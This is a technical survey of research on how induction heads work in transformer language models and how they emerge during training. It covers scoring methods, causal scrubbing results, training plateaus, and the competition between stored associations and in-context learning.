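Olsson and colleagues scored each head on two properties, averaging over ten examples, to find induction heads without reading every weight matrix.

The prefix-matching score is the average share of a head's attention that goes to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token. The test input is a start marker followed by four copies of a run of 25 random tokens, so most tokens in the fourth copy have three such targets. The paper describes averaging individual attention weights, but that average could never exceed 0.5 because the targets share the head's attention. The paper reports scores as high as 0.94, so the score must add up the attention to all of a token's targets.

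The copying score measures how much a head raises the logit of the token it attends to, relative to the other tokens in the sequence. The calculation uses a separate sequence of 25 random tokens. It converts the head's output directly into logits, subtracts the mean and sets negative values to zero, then compares the increase for the attended token with the increase for all the tokens in the sequence. A score of 1 means that the head raises only the attended token's logit, and −1 means that it raises only the logits of other tokens.

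In small attention-only models, both scores agreed well with measures computed from the weights. In large models, the two scores can differ. One head in a 40-layer model, which helped to translate between English, French and German, had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20. Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers process the head's output further. The copies always lie 25 tokens apart, so a head that simply looks 24 places back could also get a high prefix-matching score.

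### How much of a real head does the circuit explain?

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research contributed a replication that appears as a comment in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Redwood had found induction heads reliably in two-layer attention-only models, often with one previous-token head in the first layer and one induction head in the second. To test the description, the researchers replaced a head's attention with an idealized pattern and calculated

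(loss without the head − loss with the idealized head) / (loss without the head − original loss)

An idealized head that performs as well as the real one scores 100%. For the previous-token head, attending to exactly the previous token scored 99%. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact one-token matches scored about 65%, and adding matches on the last two tokens, as in [A][B][C] … [A][B] → [C], raised the score to about 75%. These patterns leave about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained, and Scherlis noted that the head also matched some tokens with similar meanings.

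Redwood later ran a stricter test, described in *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. The method feeds a different, randomly chosen text to every part of the computation that is unimportant under the hypothesis being tested. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should barely change. The model had two attention-only layers with eight heads each, and the test used web text that ended in tokens for which induction is often helpful. The original loss was 0.160, and giving the induction heads unrelated text raised it to 0.213. The percentages below show how much of that difference was recovered under each hypothesis.

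| What the induction heads may use | Recovered |
|---|---|
| Values from the token embeddings only | 90% |
| Keys from exact previous-token attention only | 79% |
| Queries from the token embeddings only | 51% |
| All three restrictions together (the textbook circuit) | 35% |
| Average first-layer attention; last three tokens for keys and queries | 76% |
| The same, with an allowance in the queries for heads that attend to copies of the current token | 86% |

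The 35% is consistent with the earlier 99% because the later test changed more of the model. Scherlis's test idealized only the previous-token head, while the later one also cut the induction heads off from every other first-layer head. The previous-token head does attend to the previous token, but the induction heads also use other information. Several first-layer heads attend to copies of the current token and pass on a transformed version of it, which the induction heads' queries rely on. The researchers also suggested that induction heads respond more strongly when two tokens match instead of one.

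These results are for text, where a model can benefit from approximate matches and from knowing which words tend to recur. Random repeats test whether a model can look up a token, but they can't show that a head relies only on the textbook circuit when it processes English text.

### Repeated blocks of six letters

Training on repeats can produce something quite different from induction. An independent researcher trained small attention-only models on 24-letter sequences in which a random six-letter block appeared four times, as in ABCDEFABCDEFABCDEFABCDEF. The researcher compared a two-layer model with two one-layer models, one with smeared keys. Each layer had four heads.

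The block length never changed, so the models could use position. The next letter is always the one five places before the current letter. It's also possible to find it by elimination: if the six letters are all different, the next letter can't be any of the last five. The researcher looked for both strategies in the weights with a summary of each table's eigenvalues λ,

Σ λ / Σ |λ|

which is near 1 if the table makes a token more likely to appear again and near −1 if it makes it less likely. The direct path was near −1 in all three models, so each avoided repeating the current letter. In the smeared-key model, two heads seemed to copy the letter five places back, and the other two suppressed the last few letters. The ordinary one-layer model copied from about the last ten letters, favouring the nearest. The researcher gave losses for the other two models:

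| Test | One layer, smeared keys | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test sequences | 1.24 | 1.40 |
| Blocks with doubled letters, such as AABBCC | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Two different blocks, then the first block twice | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Two different blocks, then the second block twice | 0.73 | 6.42 |

The last two rows cover only the final 12 letters. Uniform guessing gives a loss of 3.26, and the lowest achievable loss for ordinary sequences is about 0.71 if the loss covers all 23 predictions after the first letter. Both models had therefore learned most of the pattern, and the one-layer model did slightly better.

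A model that uses elimination avoids repeating the current letter, so it fails on doubled letters. Blocks as extreme as AABBCC are rare, but about 21% of random blocks have at least one letter that comes twice in a row, counting the step from the end of one block to the start of the next. The researcher found this weakness by reading the weights, before testing for it.

In the last two tests, the model receives a sequence such as XYZRSTABCDEF, which never occurs in training, followed by a repeat of one of the two blocks. The researcher had predicted from the weights that the two-layer model would favour the first block and the smeared-key model the second. Both predictions were right, although the smeared-key model's preference was weak.

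The losses also cast doubt on these descriptions. If all the letters are different, a textbook induction head would get at least ten of the 12 letters right whichever block came back. The two-layer model's loss of 6.42 is much worse than guessing, so it must have confidently predicted the wrong letters. That fits a model that copies from fixed places in the first block, whatever the current letter is. The researcher thought the model located the first copy of the next letter through K-composition, but was less confident about its algorithm than about the other two models' algorithms. The smeared-key model must do more than copy from five places back. That rule gets six of the 12 letters wrong when the first block returns, and even uniform guessing on those six would give an average loss of 1.63, well above the reported 0.99. Oddly, the one-layer model seems closer to real induction than the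 two-layer model.

### Longer matches and chains of lookups

One-token lookup is ambiguous when a token has had several different successors, and matching more than one token usually settles the choice.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, define an induction head that can match any number of tokens:

prediction = Σ_s π_s x_s

Here x_s is the token at an earlier position s, and the weights π_s come from a softmax over how well the n − 1 tokens just before s match the last n − 1 tokens of the sequence. The ordinary induction head is the case n = 2. If several places match equally well, the prediction averages over them, but in Sanford and colleagues' task only the most recent match counts.

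Wang, Yu and colleagues proved that two attention layers are enough. For n = 2, one head per layer can approximate the rule with an error that doesn't depend on the sequence length. Longer matches need more heads in the first layer, because each position has to store the tokens one place back, two places back and so on. With H heads, the error is at most (C/H)^q, where q can be any positive integer and C grows in proportion to n. The number of heads therefore has to grow roughly with the length of the match. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) also shows that two layers can represent induction heads for Markov chains of any order, in which the next token depends on a fixed number of preceding ones.

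Another extension uses the result of one lookup to start the next. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, gives the example "baebcabebdea". The last letter is "a", and "b" followed the previous "a", so the first lookup gives "b". The second lookup goes from that "b" to the previous "b", which "c" followed, so the answer to this two-hop task is "c". Under a standard conjecture about parallel computation, the number of layers needed for k hops grows at least in proportion to log k, unless the model becomes very large.

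### Selective induction heads

In the tasks so far, the sequence determined which token followed which. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) uses sequences that instead determine how far back to look. Each token depends on the one k places before it, and this distance, called the lag, is fixed within a sequence but varies between sequences. The probability that one token leads to another is the same in every sequence, so the model can store it in its weights and has to work out only the lag from the context.

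Suppose "a" usually leads to "b", "b" to "c" and "c" to "a", each with a probability of 90%, and each of the other two outcomes has a probability of 5%. The lag is either 1 or 2, and the sequence so far is

a a b b c c a

With a lag of 1, three of the six steps would be unlikely, such as "a" to "a". With a lag of 2, every step is likely, so the next token depends on the "c" two places before it, and the best prediction is "a". A model that assumed a lag of 1 would predict "b".

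D'Angelo and colleagues showed how three attention layers can do this:

1. The first layer compares the possible lags at each position. It divides its attention among the tokens at those distances, in proportion to how likely each was to lead to the current token. At the second "c" in the example, the weights are 5% against 90%, or 0.05 and 0.95 after normalization.
2. The second layer collects these weights from all earlier positions. If there are K consecutive lags to choose from, it needs K heads to use all the evidence, because a single head would mix up the weights for different lags unless it skipped most positions.
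3. The third layer averages the weights for each lag and attends to the token at the best one. In the example, the averages over the last five positions are 0.32 for a lag of 1 and 0.68 for a lag of 2.

In the last step, the selective induction head copies a token like an ordinary induction head, but selects the position using evidence accumulated over the sequence instead of a match with the current token. The output layer then applies the stored probabilities to the copied token, so the circuit wouldn't work for a new set of probabilities.

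The researchers trained models on sequences of 128 tokens from an alphabet of five. Three-layer attention-only models matched the hand-built circuit and came close to the best possible predictions, and adding a fourth layer brought no improvement. Two-layer models failed with every combination of heads the researchers tried, but this is an experimental result, not a proof like that of Sanford and colleagues. In the trained three-layer models, the attention patterns looked almost the same as the hand-built circuit's in the first and third layers and differed somewhat in the second.

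When the second layer had fewer heads than there were lags, trained models outperformed a hand-built circuit with a single head. The trained models must combine the evidence more efficiently, in a way that D'Angelo and colleagues describe as superposing information but could not interpret. As with Anthropic's skip-trigram models, "superposing" may only be a label for an algorithm that nobody has worked out yet.

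## Why does learning stall and then jump?

A model with enough layers and heads for a task can still take a long time to learn it. When the answer depends on one or two earlier tokens, the loss often falls a little, stays almost flat for a long stretch of training, and then drops quickly. Researchers call this pattern abrupt learning and the flat stretch a plateau. Most explanations start from the gradient, which measures how strongly the loss depends on each weight, and from how an untrained head spreads its attention almost evenly.

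### One useful token among fifty

Suppose a head can attend to 50 tokens, and only one of them, the source token of a skip-trigram, helps predict the next token. With small random weights, all attention scores are close to zero, so each token gets about 2% of the attention. Let v_j be the head's output under full attention to token j, so that its actual output is h = Σ_j A_j v_j. Differentiating gives

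∂h/∂v_j = A_j

∂h/∂s_j = A_j (v_j − h)

The OV circuit determines v_j and the QK circuit determines the score s_j. Both formulas contain A_j, so the useful token's signal reaches both circuits at 2% of its full strength. The QK circuit also depends on what the OV circuit has learned, because more attention to a token lowers the loss only if v_j already points towards the right answer, and at the start it doesn't. The head therefore has to learn some of the output before it can learn where to attend, and it learns the output slowly because its attention is spread out.

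Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, worked this out for a toy model. The input is a sequence of T random vectors of dimension d, and the target is a fixed linear function of the last one. The model has one attention score per position and one output matrix. Two numbers describe its progress: u, the share of the correct output matrix it has learned, and Δ, the lead of the useful token's score over the others. With α = 1/(1 + (T − 1) e^(−Δ)) for the attention to the useful token, and u rescaled so that its target is 1, their equations are

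du/dt = [α(1 − αu) − (1 − α)² u/(T − 1)] / d

dΔ/dt = α(1 − α) [u(1 − αu) + (1 − α) u²/(T − 1)]

Both numbers start at zero. At that point Δ doesn't move at all, and u grows at a rate of 1/(Td), which is 50 times slower than it would with perfect attention. Solving the equations numerically for T = 50 and d = 64 gives this course:

| Time | Share of the output learned | Attention to the useful token | Remaining squared error |
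|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| 200 | 6% | 2.3% | 99.7% |
| 400 | 15% | 4% | 99% |
| 500 | 24% | 11% | 95% |
| 560 | 49% | 75% | 40% |
| 600 | 74% | 92% | 10% |

The error barely falls at first because, under uniform attention, even a perfect output matrix would remove only 1/T of the error, or 2%. Meanwhile, the output matrix and the attention strengthen each other, and most of the improvement occurs between times 500 and 600.

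In simulations of the toy model, the plateau lasted about 1.51 T^0.99 d^0.49, so doubling the context length T roughly doubled the plateau. If the useful token appears B times, T/B replaces T, so the plateau is about as long with five copies among 50 tokens as with one among ten.

Zucchet and colleagues found the same pattern in full transformers, with different exponents. In one recall task, a model reads pairs of tokens, then sees the first token of one pair again and must supply its partner. The time to reach 5% accuracy grew with the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so twice as many pairs took almost five times as long. They suspect that the exponent is high because the model has to learn two attention patterns together. Repeating the queried token within the context made learning up to four times faster, but too much repetition encouraged a shortcut in which the model outputs the most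 frequent partner without looking anything up.

### The order in which an induction head forms

*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) had already traced the jump to several steps that depend on one another. Reddy trained a two-layer attention network with a classifier on top to predict an item's label, given eight labeled items before it. There were 32 possible labels. Accuracy first rose slowly while attention still looked unstructured, because the network had learned to guess among the labels in its context, which raises the chance of success from 1/32 to 1/8. Then the attention patterns of both layers appeared together and accuracy jumped.

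Reddy explained this with a simplified loss that contains three softmaxes, one inside another: those of the two attention layers and the classifier. At the start, only the classifier has a gradient. Its size is

(L − N) / (L(2N + 1))

for L possible labels and N pairs in the context. That is 0.044 in the experiment, and zero if every label appears in every context, since guessing among the labels present is then no better than guessing among all of them. Reddy tested this case by setting both numbers to eight. Only two of six training runs learned the task, and the other four settled on a worse solution. The easy partial solution seems to be what gets the rest started, although six runs are not many.

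Reddy had assumed the form of those three steps. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, by Tiberiu Muşat and colleagues, derived them from a model with full weight matrices. Its task also consists of items and labels, this time random vectors. A context of 49 tokens holds 24 item-label pairs and a query. The model has two attention layers with one head each and 28D² weights, where D is the dimension of the vectors, so a model with D = 48 would have 64,512 weights.

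Yet only 19 combinations of these weights ever change. The proof uses symmetry. Rotating all the items and labels together doesn't change the data distribution, so the average gradient can't favour any direction among them. Because the weights also start at zero, each block of a weight matrix is always zero, a multiple of the identity, a multiple of a fixed matrix that links an item's position to its label's, or a sum of those two multiples.

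Only three of the 19 parameters grew large during training, and together they make an induction head. One controls the first layer's attention from each label to its item, another controls the second layer's matching, and the third controls the output. When the researchers held the other 16 at zero, the head formed slightly sooner, so it did not need them.

Muşat and colleagues proved that when only these three can change, they form in the reverse of the order the model uses them. The output forms first, because even uniform attention returns an average that includes the right label. Its gradient is proportional to 1/N, so it takes time proportional to N. The second layer forms next, using a weak signal from the untrained first layer, where each label already retrieves a little information about its own item. This signal is diluted twice, so the time grows with N². Once the second layer works,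 the first has a strong gradient and forms quickly.

Twice as many pairs therefore take about four times as long, close to the fivefold increase in the recall experiment. The quick finish also explains how the two layers can form in sequence but appear to change together, as both Reddy and Zucchet observed.

### Plateaus where a simpler rule already works

Some loss curves have several plateaus, and the model makes better predictions on each one than on the last. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) studied sequences in which the next token depends on the n − 1 tokens before it, with probabilities that differ between sequences. The model must estimate them by counting what followed earlier occurrences of the same n − 1 tokens. The paper showed that predictors using a shorter context are near-stationary points, where the gradient almost vanishes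 although the loss could still fall.

For example, suppose "b" follows "a" 90% of the time if "c" came before the "a", and 10% of the time if "d" did, and both cases are equally common. A predictor that uses only "a" gives "b" a probability of 50%, which is 40 percentage points too low in the "c" case and 40 too high in the "d" case. A weight's gradient is the average of the error multiplied by the weight's effect on the prediction. If nothing in the model distinguishes "c" from "d", that effect is the same in both cases, so the errors cancel.

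The formula for ∂h/∂s_j shows why a head that attends to "a" is slow to learn to attend to "c". The gradient for the score of "c" is scaled by the head's attention to "c", which is close to zero. The score of "a" has no gradient either, because h already equals the value of "a". Under uniform attention, the same scaling weakens the signal, but once a head attends mostly to another token, it removes the signal almost completely.

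The experiment used a vocabulary of five tokens and sequences of 32 tokens, in which the next token depended on the previous two. Two heads in the first layer collected earlier tokens for a head in the second layer to match.

| Stage | First head | Second head |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Uniform | Uniform |
| Plateau | Previous token | Previous token |
| End | Previous token | Token before the previous one |

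The theorem holds in the limit of very long sequences and very large attention scores, and it describes only the places where training slows down. Varre and colleagues suggest that random variation between batches or the curvature of the loss eventually moves the model past them, but they did not analyse how.

If a model has learned only the bigram statistics of the skip-trigram task and its heads still attend uniformly over a 50-token context, each head passes on 2% of the source token's signal. This dilution makes the gradient small but not zero, and can by itself stall the loss at the bigram level.

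Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, also found that heads in a single layer first attend to the same place. In their data, the next token depends on the last 12 tokens, divided into three groups of four, with the nearest group mattering most and the farthest least. Three heads could take one group each, but all three first attend to the nearest. Then one head moves to the middle group, and later another moves to the farthest.

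The attention heads start out almost alike, and the nearest group gives all of them the strongest gradient. Small initial differences grow until one head shifts to another group, and the others adjust their output to cancel the errors it makes during the shift. When all heads started with identical weights, the model learned only one group. When the three groups mattered equally, it learned one first and then the other two together. With little training data, the model that did best on held-out data had completed fewer stages, so a model that lacks a pattern may have had too few examples to learn it.

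Yüksel and colleagues proved the main steps for a simplified version with squared error, in which each group is a single position and attention depends only on position. The proof for the later stages also assumes that the departing head has already started moving towards the next group.

### What a stalled model produces

The attention pattern can improve while the loss stays flat. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer model on sequences of 16 random numbers from 1 to 16. The first output copies the first number, and every later output is the sum of two neighbouring numbers, modulo 17. They removed the softmax from the attention head, a variant known as linear attention, to rule out the softmax's small gradients as the cause of a plateau, but the loss still plateaued.

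During the plateau, the model got the copied number right but mostly repeated itself elsewhere. Within about 50 training steps, roughly 80% of its outputs were equal to the next one. Its internal vectors at different output positions became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. The vectors were not parallel before the attention layer, so that layer caused the similarity. If a head collects nearly the same mixture of tokens at every position, the later layers have little information to tell the positions apart.

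Between steps 50 and 150 the loss barely moved, but the share of attention on the correct numbers was already rising. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention at the correct positions by ten from the start, the model learned faster and the similarity was limited to about 0.6. Reducing that attention prolonged the plateau. When they gave a new model the final attention and embedding weights and trained only the rest, there was no significant plateau. Starting with the final feed-forward layer, or with the final embeddings and output layer, did not help.

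Gopalani and Hu saw a benefit only from correct attention, which fits the toy model of Zucchet and colleagues only in part. For T = 50 and d = 64, the toy model's error falls to 20% at time 580. Starting with correct attention would reduce that to 52, and starting with a correct output matrix would reduce it to 64. However, Gopalani and Hu never fixed the head's own value and output matrices, the closest counterpart to the toy model's output matrix, without also fixing its attention.

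Not every task has a long plateau. The plateau was very brief when models learned to copy a sequence in order, and the loss showed no plateau when they learned to repeat its first token throughout. This is another reason to be careful with runs that repeat at a fixed distance, because a model may learn them without the delay of learning to match tokens by content.

### Chance and sparsity

The jump comes at different times in training runs that differ only in their random seed. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined Pythia, a family of open language models with saved checkpoints, using ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. One prompt repeated a string and stopped just before its final "9". Some of the smaller models never learned to predict the "9". All ten models at each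 of the two largest sizes learned to do so, but at different points in training. Larger models learned earlier on average.

They then took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint that succeeded and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the improvement. The test favors a positive result because they chose the heads for their effect on the same prompt. Most checkpoints are also 1,000 steps apart, so an apparent jump could have taken several hundred steps.

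To control the difficulty, Baherwani and colleagues used a task with a known attention pattern. The input has S random bits. Each output bit is 1 if an odd number of s chosen input bits are 1, and the choice stays the same throughout training. With S = 16 and s = 3, a one-layer model learned the output bits abruptly at different times, in an order that depended on the seed.

| Input bits | What models could learn in 10,000 steps |
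|---|---|
| 8 | Every value of s |
| 16 | Few or many relevant bits, with difficulty around half |
| 32 | Almost nothing except s = 1 and s = 32 |

Medium sparsity is hardest, which may be because it allows the most possible patterns. There are 16 ways to choose one bit out of 16, 560 ways to choose three and 12,870 ways to choose eight. Finding only some of the relevant bits also doesn't help, since a model that attends to seven of eight can predict no better than a coin toss. Length matters separately, since there are 496 ways to choose two bits out of 32, fewer than the 560 that models handled with 16 bits.

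Artificially raising the correct attention scores made the model learn smoothly and almost immediately, so the calculation itself was not the obstacle. A similar intervention worked on sequences from cellular automata, where each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With 512 cells per row, models without the intervention made no progress in 10,000 steps, while models with it left the plateau after about 100.

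A skip-trigram has a single source token, which resembles the easy case s = 1. We can therefore infer little about the skip-trigram task from the result for medium sparsity, but the effect of length should carry over. Baherwani and colleagues also caution that their synthetic tasks depend on position, and that content-based patterns, such as induction, may behave differently.

### Attention that starts on the wrong token

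In the accounts so far, attention moves towards tokens that help prediction, but *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose attention first moves towards the most common token, whether or not it helps. In the paper's data, the next token depends only on the current one. In one experiment with four tokens, the most common made up 75% of the data and the rarest 1%. The model has one attention layer and no direct path from input to output, so even the current token reaches the output only through attention.

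Training from very small weights goes through a cycle:

1. The embeddings and the output matrix align along one direction set by the token frequencies. The attention weights stay near their starting values because their gradient vanishes at zero.
2. The attention weights grow exponentially, and every token attends more to the most common one. This is the focus stage.
3. The embeddings of the rarer tokens shrink, which weakens their attention to the common token. This is the dilution stage.
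4. Small differences in frequency among the rarer tokens open a new direction in the embeddings, and the process begins again with the next most common token.

Chen and colleagues saw similar shifts when they trained the same simple model on Wikipedia text and children's stories. Attention first concentrated on whitespace and other common tokens, then spread out again.

According to the theory, synthetic tasks with uniform random data lack one of the causes of stalling in text. The first update to the output weights for each token i is proportional to π_i − 1/d, where π_i is the token's frequency and d is the vocabulary size. If all tokens are equally common, this is zero. The embeddings then get no update either, because their gradient depends on the same differences, so the cycle can't start in the way the paper describes.

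### What the proofs simplify

These works agree that attention is the slow part to learn, and most of those that train the output weights find that those weights change first. They disagree on whether softmax causes the jump. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) analysed a single head that learns to copy the previous token, the task of the first layer in an induction circuit. It calculated the most probable attention pattern for a given number of training sequences, rather than following training step by step. With softmax, the pattern switched suddenly from uniform to previous-token attention at about 300 sequences. With linear attention, the pattern was also uniform at first, but previous-token attention then sharpened gradually between about 300 and 800 sequences.

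Gopalani and Hu nevertheless saw a sudden drop in loss with linear attention. Both results can be right, because the earlier one concerns the amount of data and theirs concerns the number of training steps. When a model multiplies attention by a learned value to produce its output, training already has the feedback needed for a sudden drop over time, with or without softmax.

The proofs also rely on different simplified models.

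| Work | Model in the theory | Main simplifications |
|---|---|---|
| Zucchet and colleagues | One layer, one head | Attention scores are free parameters, independent of the tokens |
| Muşat and colleagues | Two layers, one head each | Merged query and key weights, no value matrices, weights that start at zero |
| Varre and colleagues | Two layers, several heads in the first | Orthogonal embeddings, fixed values in the second layer, very long sequences |
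| Yüksel and colleagues | One layer, several heads | Squared error, attention based only on position |
| Chen and colleagues | One layer, one head | No direct path, very small initial weights, unlimited data and context |
| Lavie and colleagues | One layer, one head | Merged query and key weights, very large width, the previous token as a given target |

Orthogonal embeddings, such as one-hot embeddings, keep tokens from interfering with one another, so a few numbers can describe a whole matrix. Learned embeddings overlap, and a standard model would not stay exactly within 19 directions. However, when Muşat and colleagues trained a standard two-layer attention-only model, the same three patterns dominated its weights, with some noise around them.

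Merging the query and key weights into one matrix changes the timing. With separate matrices, the gradient of each is proportional to the other, so if both start at zero, neither changes. If both start very small, they grow exponentially, as in the focus stage. A merged matrix can move away from zero immediately. The proof that an induction head takes time proportional to N² to form relies on the merged matrix, and separate matrices could add a further delay.

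Freezing part of a model removes any plateau that learning that part would cause. In the model of Varre and colleagues, the second layer copies tokens correctly from the start, so their theory can't show a stall caused by an untrained output. The toy model of Zucchet and colleagues has no queries or keys, so it can't show a stall caused by the difficulty of matching tokens by content.

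## When two rules predict the same token, which does the model learn?

A stored skip-trigram and an induction head can predict the same token, as in the "Dursley" example. Either rule lowers the loss, so the text alone doesn't determine which one a model will learn. Researchers have studied which one models learn by using tasks where some associations hold in every sequence and others hold in only one. They call using stored associations in-weights learning, and using pairings from the current sequence in-context learning.

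### Bigrams with exceptions

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, built such a task from a small collection of Shakespeare's text. They counted how often each of 65 characters follows each of the others, and generated new sequences from these global bigram statistics. The exceptions were a few trigger characters. Within a sequence, each trigger was always followed by its own randomly chosen output character. If "a" is a trigger, "b" may follow every "a" in one sequence and "s" in another.

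A model can't infer a trigger's output until that output has appeared once, so Bietti and colleagues measured accuracy from the trigger's second appearance on. A two-layer transformer got over 99% of these outputs right when the triggers were the same in all sequences, and 95% when each sequence had its own triggers. A one-layer transformer reached only about 55%, though uniform guessing would get 1.5%. It may have done better than guessing because an output character is unusually common in its own sequence, so copying frequent characters helps.

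The choice of triggers also affected what the two-layer model learned. With fixed triggers, its induction head worked only after those characters, which suggests that the QK circuit had stored a list of them. With random triggers, the head worked after every repeated character, so its prediction could conflict with the global statistics. The model often followed the induction head, but tended to follow the global statistics when the character the head had looked up was already one of their top predictions. This is sensible because "tx" is so rare in English that an "x" after an earlier "t" means "t" is probably a trigger, whereas an "h" means it is probably an ordinary character.

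### Weight matrices as associative memories

To follow the learning of both rules, Bietti and colleagues described each weight matrix as an associative memory, a store of input-output pairs:

W = Σ_ij α_ij v_j u_iᵀ

Here u_i is the embedding of input i, v_j is the embedding of output j, and α_ij is the strength of the association between them. The outer product v_j u_iᵀ is a matrix that turns u_i into v_j and turns any vector perpendicular to u_i into zero, provided that u_i has length 1. If all the embeddings are perpendicular to one another, then

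v_jᵀ W u_i = α_ij

so each association can be read back exactly. The entries of the QK and OV tables are scores of this kind.

Random vectors are nearly perpendicular when their dimension d is large, with a typical overlap of 1/√d. Bietti and colleagues mostly used d = 128, which gives an overlap of 0.09. If a matrix uses such vectors to store one output for each of 65 characters with strength 1, correct pairs score about 1 and wrong pairs typically score within about 0.14 of zero, so the correct output is easy to distinguish.

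Gradient descent naturally produces matrices of this form. If W has to predict an output from an input token z, and the embeddings are fixed, the gradient of the loss is

Σ_k E[(p̂(k|z) − p(k|z)) v_k u_zᵀ]

where p̂ is the model's probability and p is the true one. Each step adds the outer product for outputs that the model predicts too rarely and subtracts it for those it predicts too often.

A simplified two-layer model with fixed random embeddings needs only four such memories. A feed-forward layer can store the global bigrams, with the logarithm of each bigram's probability as its strength. The induction circuit needs the other three:

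- The first layer's key matrix links each position to the one before it.
- The second layer's key matrix links each trigger to the copy of it that the first layer wrote into the next position.
- The second layer's output matrix links each attended token to its own logit.

When Bietti and colleagues trained all four together, the model learned the global bigrams quickly and the induction head later. The bigram memory reads the current token directly, while uniform attention initially dilutes the induction head's signal, as in other plateaus. Freezing some of the matrices for the first 300 steps showed that the output matrix had to be learned first, and that the second layer's key matrix was easier to learn before the first layer's than after it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* later proved the same order for a related model.

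### A good stored rule weakens the training signal

The derivative of the loss −ln p with respect to the correct token's logit is −(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that token. If a stored rule already raises p to 90%, the signal left to train an induction head on that prediction is only 10% of its maximum. The two rules can therefore compete even if they share no weights.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, calculated the size of this effect for a two-layer attention-only model. In their task, common tokens have a usual partner, as "Alan" might usually precede "Turing", but sometimes have a different one, such as "Baker". Rare tokens have no usual partner, so the model must find theirs in the context. If f_r is the share of rare tokens and f_v is the share of common ones with an unusual partner,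 a fully learned stored rule multiplies the induction head's gradient by

f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v

This factor is the share of predictions that the stored rule can't make. If 10% of tokens are rare and 20% of the rest have an unusual partner, the factor is 0.28, so the signal is less than a third of what it would be without the stored rule. The formula is exact only in the limit of a very strong stored rule and a very large vocabulary.

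The model had almost fully learned the stored rule before the parts of the induction head changed much. Musat and colleagues also proved that if the relevant pair appears b times in a context with many other pairs, the gradient is b times as large. They call this repetition "burstiness" because words in real documents tend to come in bursts.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, found a similar competition in a one-layer model with a feed-forward network. The model was given 100 items, each with one of two labels, then one of the items again without its label. Each token contained both an item and its label, so the attention layer could find the missing label without a previous-token head. The feed-forward network could instead memorize the labels, because all items came from a fixed list of K.

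They described the attention head by two numbers, the strength β of its matching and the strength w of its output. Early in training,

dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂ w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N) w e^β

where N is the number of items in the context, c₁ is the average probability that the feed-forward network still gives to the wrong label, and c₂ is another number between 0 and 1 that depends on that network. At the start c₁ is about 0.5. By the time memorization has brought it down to 0.05, the attention head learns ten times more slowly, and if c₁ reaches zero first, the head never learns to use the context.

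Memorizing takes longer when K, the number of items, is larger. Below about 10,000 items the full one-layer model memorized, and well above that number it learned to use the context. Nguyen and Reddy conclude that this threshold depends on which part of the network learns faster, not on how many labels the network can store. Near the threshold, runs with different random seeds learned one solution or the other, rarely a mixture.

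### In-context learning that fades

In these accounts, the stored rule delays or prevents learning of the rule that uses the context. By contrast, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, by Aaditya Singh and colleagues, describes a model that first learned to use the context and later stopped doing so.

Its data consisted of handwritten characters in 12,800 classes, with 20 drawings per class and a fixed label for each class. A sequence contained two drawings with their labels, followed by a new query drawing from one of the same two classes. The model could look up the label in the context or remember it from training. To tell these strategies apart, Singh and colleagues used four tests. Suppose that X had label 24 in training and Y had label 25:

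| Context | Query | Correct answer | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| X with label 0, Y with label 1 | X | 0 | Use of the pairings in the context |
| Two other classes with their own labels | X | 24 | Use of stored labels alone |
| Two other classes, one of them with label 24 | X | 24 | Use of stored labels to choose among those in the context |
| X with label 25, Y with label 24 | X | 25 by context, 24 by memory | Which strategy dominates |

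A two-layer attention-only model first learned to follow the context. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, both strategies were present, and the balance between them gradually shifted. By the end, the model answered 24 in the last test.

But the model used the context as well as the labels it had memorized. When the correct label was missing from the context, its accuracy was only 0.08%, though chance is 0.008%. When that label appeared next to the wrong drawing, the model chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time. Singh and colleagues call this strategy context-constrained in-weights learning.

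The second-layer heads carried it out with skip-trigrams of the form label … query → label. The query drawing attended to its class's label from training, and the heads copied that label to the output. Forcing a head's attention onto either label shifted the predictions toward that label. The heads therefore store the learned class-label pairs in how they direct attention, while their OV circuits only copy, as in an induction head.

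### How the strategies help and hinder each other

This similarity lets both strategies use the same second layer. When the model relies on context, the two layers form an ordinary induction circuit, in which the second layer compares the query with the drawing before each label. Later, the first-layer heads attend to the label itself instead of the previous token. Singh and colleagues believe these heads then turn the label into a typical drawing of its class, learned in training, so that the second layer can make the same comparison. They say this is hard to verify directly, but their experiments support the idea that the second layer has the same role in both strategies.

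| Experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Combine the final second layer with first layers from earlier in training | Almost the same behaviour as the original model at each point after the initial plateau |
| Freeze the first layer partway through training | The balance between the strategies stops changing |
| Train on pairings that change in every sequence | A long plateau |
| The same, with a second layer from the end of normal training | Fast learning |
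| The same, with a second layer trained only on stored labels | Learning only if that layer had seen between about 10 and 32 million sequences |
| Train fully on stored labels, then switch to normal data | In-context learning never appears |
| Prevent first-layer heads from attending to the previous token | The skip-trigrams form at about the usual pace |

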